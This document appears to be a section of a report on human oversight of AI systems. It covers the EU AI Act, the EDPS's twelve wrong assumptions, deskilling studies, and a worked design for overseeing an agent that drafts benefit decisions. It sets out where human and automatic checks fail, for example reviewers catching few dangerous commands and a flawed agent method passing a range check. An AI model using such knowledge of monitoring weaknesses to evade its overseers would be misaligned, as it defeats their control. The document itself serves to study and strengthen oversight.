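Article 14 covers causal power best of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, because it lets overseers override and stop the system. It also covers epistemic access fairly well, since overseers must be able to understand the system and interpret its output. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article would necessarily have helped the Polish job-centre advisers, whose managers discouraged overrides.

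The article covers self-control in much less detail. Knowing about automation bias does little to prevent it, as the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial showed. The article doesn't limit how many cases a person reviews in a day or mention breaks or shift lengths. A provider might try to meet the duty with a warning in the manual.

The article states that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, but it does not require the overseer to share that purpose. The racist admissions supervisor whom Sterz and colleagues describe could meet every requirement. The two-person check offers some protection against a lone overseer with bad motives, but it applies only to biometric identification. Legislators can hardly order people to mean well, but they could forbid employers to tie a reviewer's pay to approvals, and the experiment with auditors in Gujarat suggests that such terms matter.

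The article's effect will also depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether the oversight works. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but finding out whether those staff catch errors requires testing them on cases that contain errors.

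### Twelve wrong assumptions

In its 2025 report on human oversight, the EDPS lists 12 assumptions that it considers wrong and illustrates each with a case or study.

| Wrong assumption | Illustration |
|---|---|
| The system will run only in the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker missed signs of serious illness, including heart attacks |
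| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI's suggestions were wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham often followed a computer's estimate of who would reoffend |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group on England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change its use |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system |
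| Operators have the means to override | Polish job-centre advisers were too busy and had too little guidance |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
| Oversight can make up for a system's flaws | Many oncologists lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM Watson's recommendations |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret risk scores for partner violence |
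| Operators are able to do the task | Uber's safety driver was distracted before the crash in Tempe |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Robodebt staff worked to targets that put volume first |

The evidence for the EDPS's examples varies in quality. The example about explanations comes from a controlled experiment with 220 clinicians, while the EDPS cites a blog post for the Watson example. Most of the examples show that an assumption can fail, but not how often it does.

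Article 14 directly addresses automation bias and the means to override the system. It does little to counter the assumption that oversight can make up for a system's flaws, which is the assumption most likely to influence whether an organisation adopts a bad system.

### Evidence before use

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, which policymakers had not established. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm by creating a false sense of security, which leads agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that they might otherwise have had to defend. The policies also let agencies and vendors blame the person who was supposed to be checking when something goes wrong.

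Green would shift the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review both, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. For a tool that flags suspected benefit fraud, the evidence might be a trial in which staff review cases with planted errors. If staff caught only 14% of the errors, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, the agency would have to redesign the oversight or argue that the tool was safe with almost no human oversight.

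Whether weak oversight is worse than none depends on what the agency would have done without it. A reviewer who catches one error in seven does some good if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway. But if ministers approved the algorithm because they were promised a reviewer, that promise helped cause the six errors in seven that the reviewer misses. A survey of policies cannot show which situation is more common.

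Green's proposal could also protect a bad status quo, because clerks working without an algorithm make mistakes too, and nobody requires a trial before they start. An agency could address this by testing its existing process the same way. A harder problem is that the institution may be at fault. Officials like those who left the legal warning out of the Robodebt proposal could also design a trial to produce favorable results. The public review is therefore the more important half of Green's proposal, provided the reviewers can see the raw results.

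The legal scholar Johann Laux suggests what he calls institutionalised distrust of overseers in general. As the EDPS summarises it, organisations would justify each system in writing, rotate the people who supervise it, and have several people decide together. They would also keep each supervisor's powers narrow, publish how well the oversight performs in tests, and let affected people challenge decisions in court. An advantage of these rules over training is that nobody has to work out which overseers are tired, biased or dishonest.

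### Do overseers lose the skills they need?

A trial before launch measures what overseers can do at that time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers' skills later decline for lack of practice, and that newcomers may never learn the work. When the agent makes a rare and difficult mistake, there may be nobody left who understands the work well enough to notice.

Much of the evidence on skill loss concerns people who use AI to do a task, which is not quite the same as overseeing it. It includes a review of studies on students who rely on chatbots, early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and online complaints from developers about the tedium of checking an agent's work. A clerk who recalculates each claim before approving it gets far more practice than one who skims. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that people lose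 skill when they hand over the work and do not check it closely. Brain activity during an assisted task also does not establish that someone could no longer manage without help.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, provide more direct evidence from doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. They compared only colonoscopies done without the tool, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

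The study was observational, so something other than the AI tool may have caused the drop. Workload is one candidate, because the total number of colonoscopies, with and without the tool, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The patients may also have differed. Even if the tool was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill that takes years to build. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt, which should be easier to reverse. Researchers could test this by giving the tool to randomly chosen centres and measuring every few months how all the doctors perform without it.

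### Measures for developers and deployers

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for agent developers and the organisations that deploy agents. Developers could ask users to record their own view before the agent gives its recommendation, or ask at important moments what evidence would change their mind. They could also group related actions into one review and let software check whatever needs no judgement. Deployers could enforce breaks, rotate staff, and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They should not assign oversight to anyone who benefits from an approval, and should drop targets that reward volume.

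Other measures monitor the overseers. For example, software could issue a warning when review times fall but approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the metric, perhaps by leaving a file open while they take a break.

Mitchell's team drew these proposals from earlier research and did not test them together. Good evidence supports breaks and some supports planted errors, but reviewers could come to click through questions about what would change their minds without thinking. Several measures, including breaks, rotation and audits, do not rely on the overseer's judgement at the moment of decision, so they should keep working when that judgement fails.

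Some opponents expect better-aligned AI to make human overseers unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that laws require human oversight now. They add that alignment often depends on ratings from people, who may be tired.

These are good answers to someone who wants no oversight at all. They are less effective against someone who wants an AI checker to take over routine approvals, as Anthropic's classifier does, because that classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Mitchell's team also recommends automated checks as a supplement to human review, so the remaining disagreement is about which decisions people should still make.

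*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an error that a simple automatic check missed. A biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. The answer passed the check because it happened to fall within the accepted range. A scientist found the problem by examining how the agent had worked. An automatic checker that reviewed the method might also have found it, so the example supports checking methods more than it supports having people do the checking.

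### A worked design for benefit claims

Suppose a welfare agency receives 1,000 claims for housing benefit a day. It wants an AI agent to read the documents, calculate each award and draft the decision. (The quantities here are invented.)

Before launch, the agency publishes its method of calculation, and an outside inspector checks whether it is lawful. This check is needed because reviewers who see one file at a time cannot fix a flaw in the method itself, such as Robodebt's income averaging. The agency then runs a trial with planted errors and publishes the share of those errors caught and the false alarms for public review.

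Once the system is running, the agent may pay a claim in full by itself if all the records agree. A person reviews every refusal, cut or debt, and any claim with conflicting records. On a typical day the agent pays 700 claims and sends 300 to reviewers. Automatic payments can still do harm, because an overpayment this year may become a debt next year, so the agency does not recover money it overpaid through the agent's mistake.

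Each reviewer handles 20 of these claims a day, at about 15 minutes each, so the agency needs 15 reviewers. The screen first shows the consequence, such as "this will stop the claimant's rent payment on Friday", and then the facts it depends on. Reviewers can open the agent's full log, but the agency can't expect them to read it every time. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading, to answer one trivia question. For four of the 20 claims, the reviewer calculates the award before seeing the agent's draft. This gives reviewers practice and shows how often they abandon a right answer after seeing the draft.

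Each reviewer also gets one claim a day with a planted error, and the system never acts on that claim. Someone who catches 48 of 60 planted errors over three months has a true catch rate between about 68% and 88%.

About 40 claims a day involve ending someone's benefit completely or creating a large debt. A second reviewer in another office decides these claims without seeing the first reviewer's answer. If each reviewer misses 40% of errors, 16% of errors get past both when their mistakes are independent, and 28% when the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5.

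A separate team, which reports to the inspector, rechecks a random 30 of the reviewed claims and 35 of the automatic payments each day and examines how the agent reached each result. If reviewers miss 12 errors a day, this team will catch only one or two of them, too few to protect most claimants. But over a month of 20 working days it will catch about 24, enough to notice if most involve people with irregular earnings. Claimants can also report mistakes directly to this team. Counting the second reviews and rechecks, the agency needs about 21 people.

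Any reviewer can put a decision on hold, and existing claimants keep receiving their previous payments in the meantime. The shift supervisor can stop the agent from drafting a category of decisions, such as those about debts. The inspector can suspend the agent by revoking its access to the payment system, and managers cannot restore that access on their own.

The agency must also be able to cope with a suspension. If a claim takes 30 minutes by hand, the agency's 21 reviewers could process only about 220 of the 1,000 daily claims, and managers would press the inspector not to act. The agency therefore keeps trained reserve staff and can make provisional payments.

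| Choice | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays some claims without review | Turan's model favours asking people less often, but Yan's experiment found no benefit | Which claims are safe enough |
| 20 claims per reviewer a day | Catch rates fell over long sessions among mammogram readers and Anthropic's testers | The number, and the 15 minutes |
| The screen opens with the consequence | People approved fewer bad requests in a small experiment by Hossain and colleagues | How to word it |
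| Reviewers decide four claims before seeing the draft | Physicians often gave up right answers, but the order made little difference to accuracy in one trial | Whether four a day keeps skills up |
| One planted error a day | Students found more real targets, but only of the kind they had seen planted | Which errors to plant |
| Fixed pay and random rechecks | Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly under a similar system | How many claims to recheck |
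| An outsider can suspend the agent | Robodebt, a single case | Who the inspector is and when to act |

The agency could replace some of these judgements with evidence once the system is running. Its 15 reviewers together see about 300 planted errors a month. If they caught 80% of those in the first half of the day and 60% in the second, 20 claims would be too many. The agency can't measure how many wrongful refusals are acceptable in return for faster payments, so it should put that question to the public review before launch.
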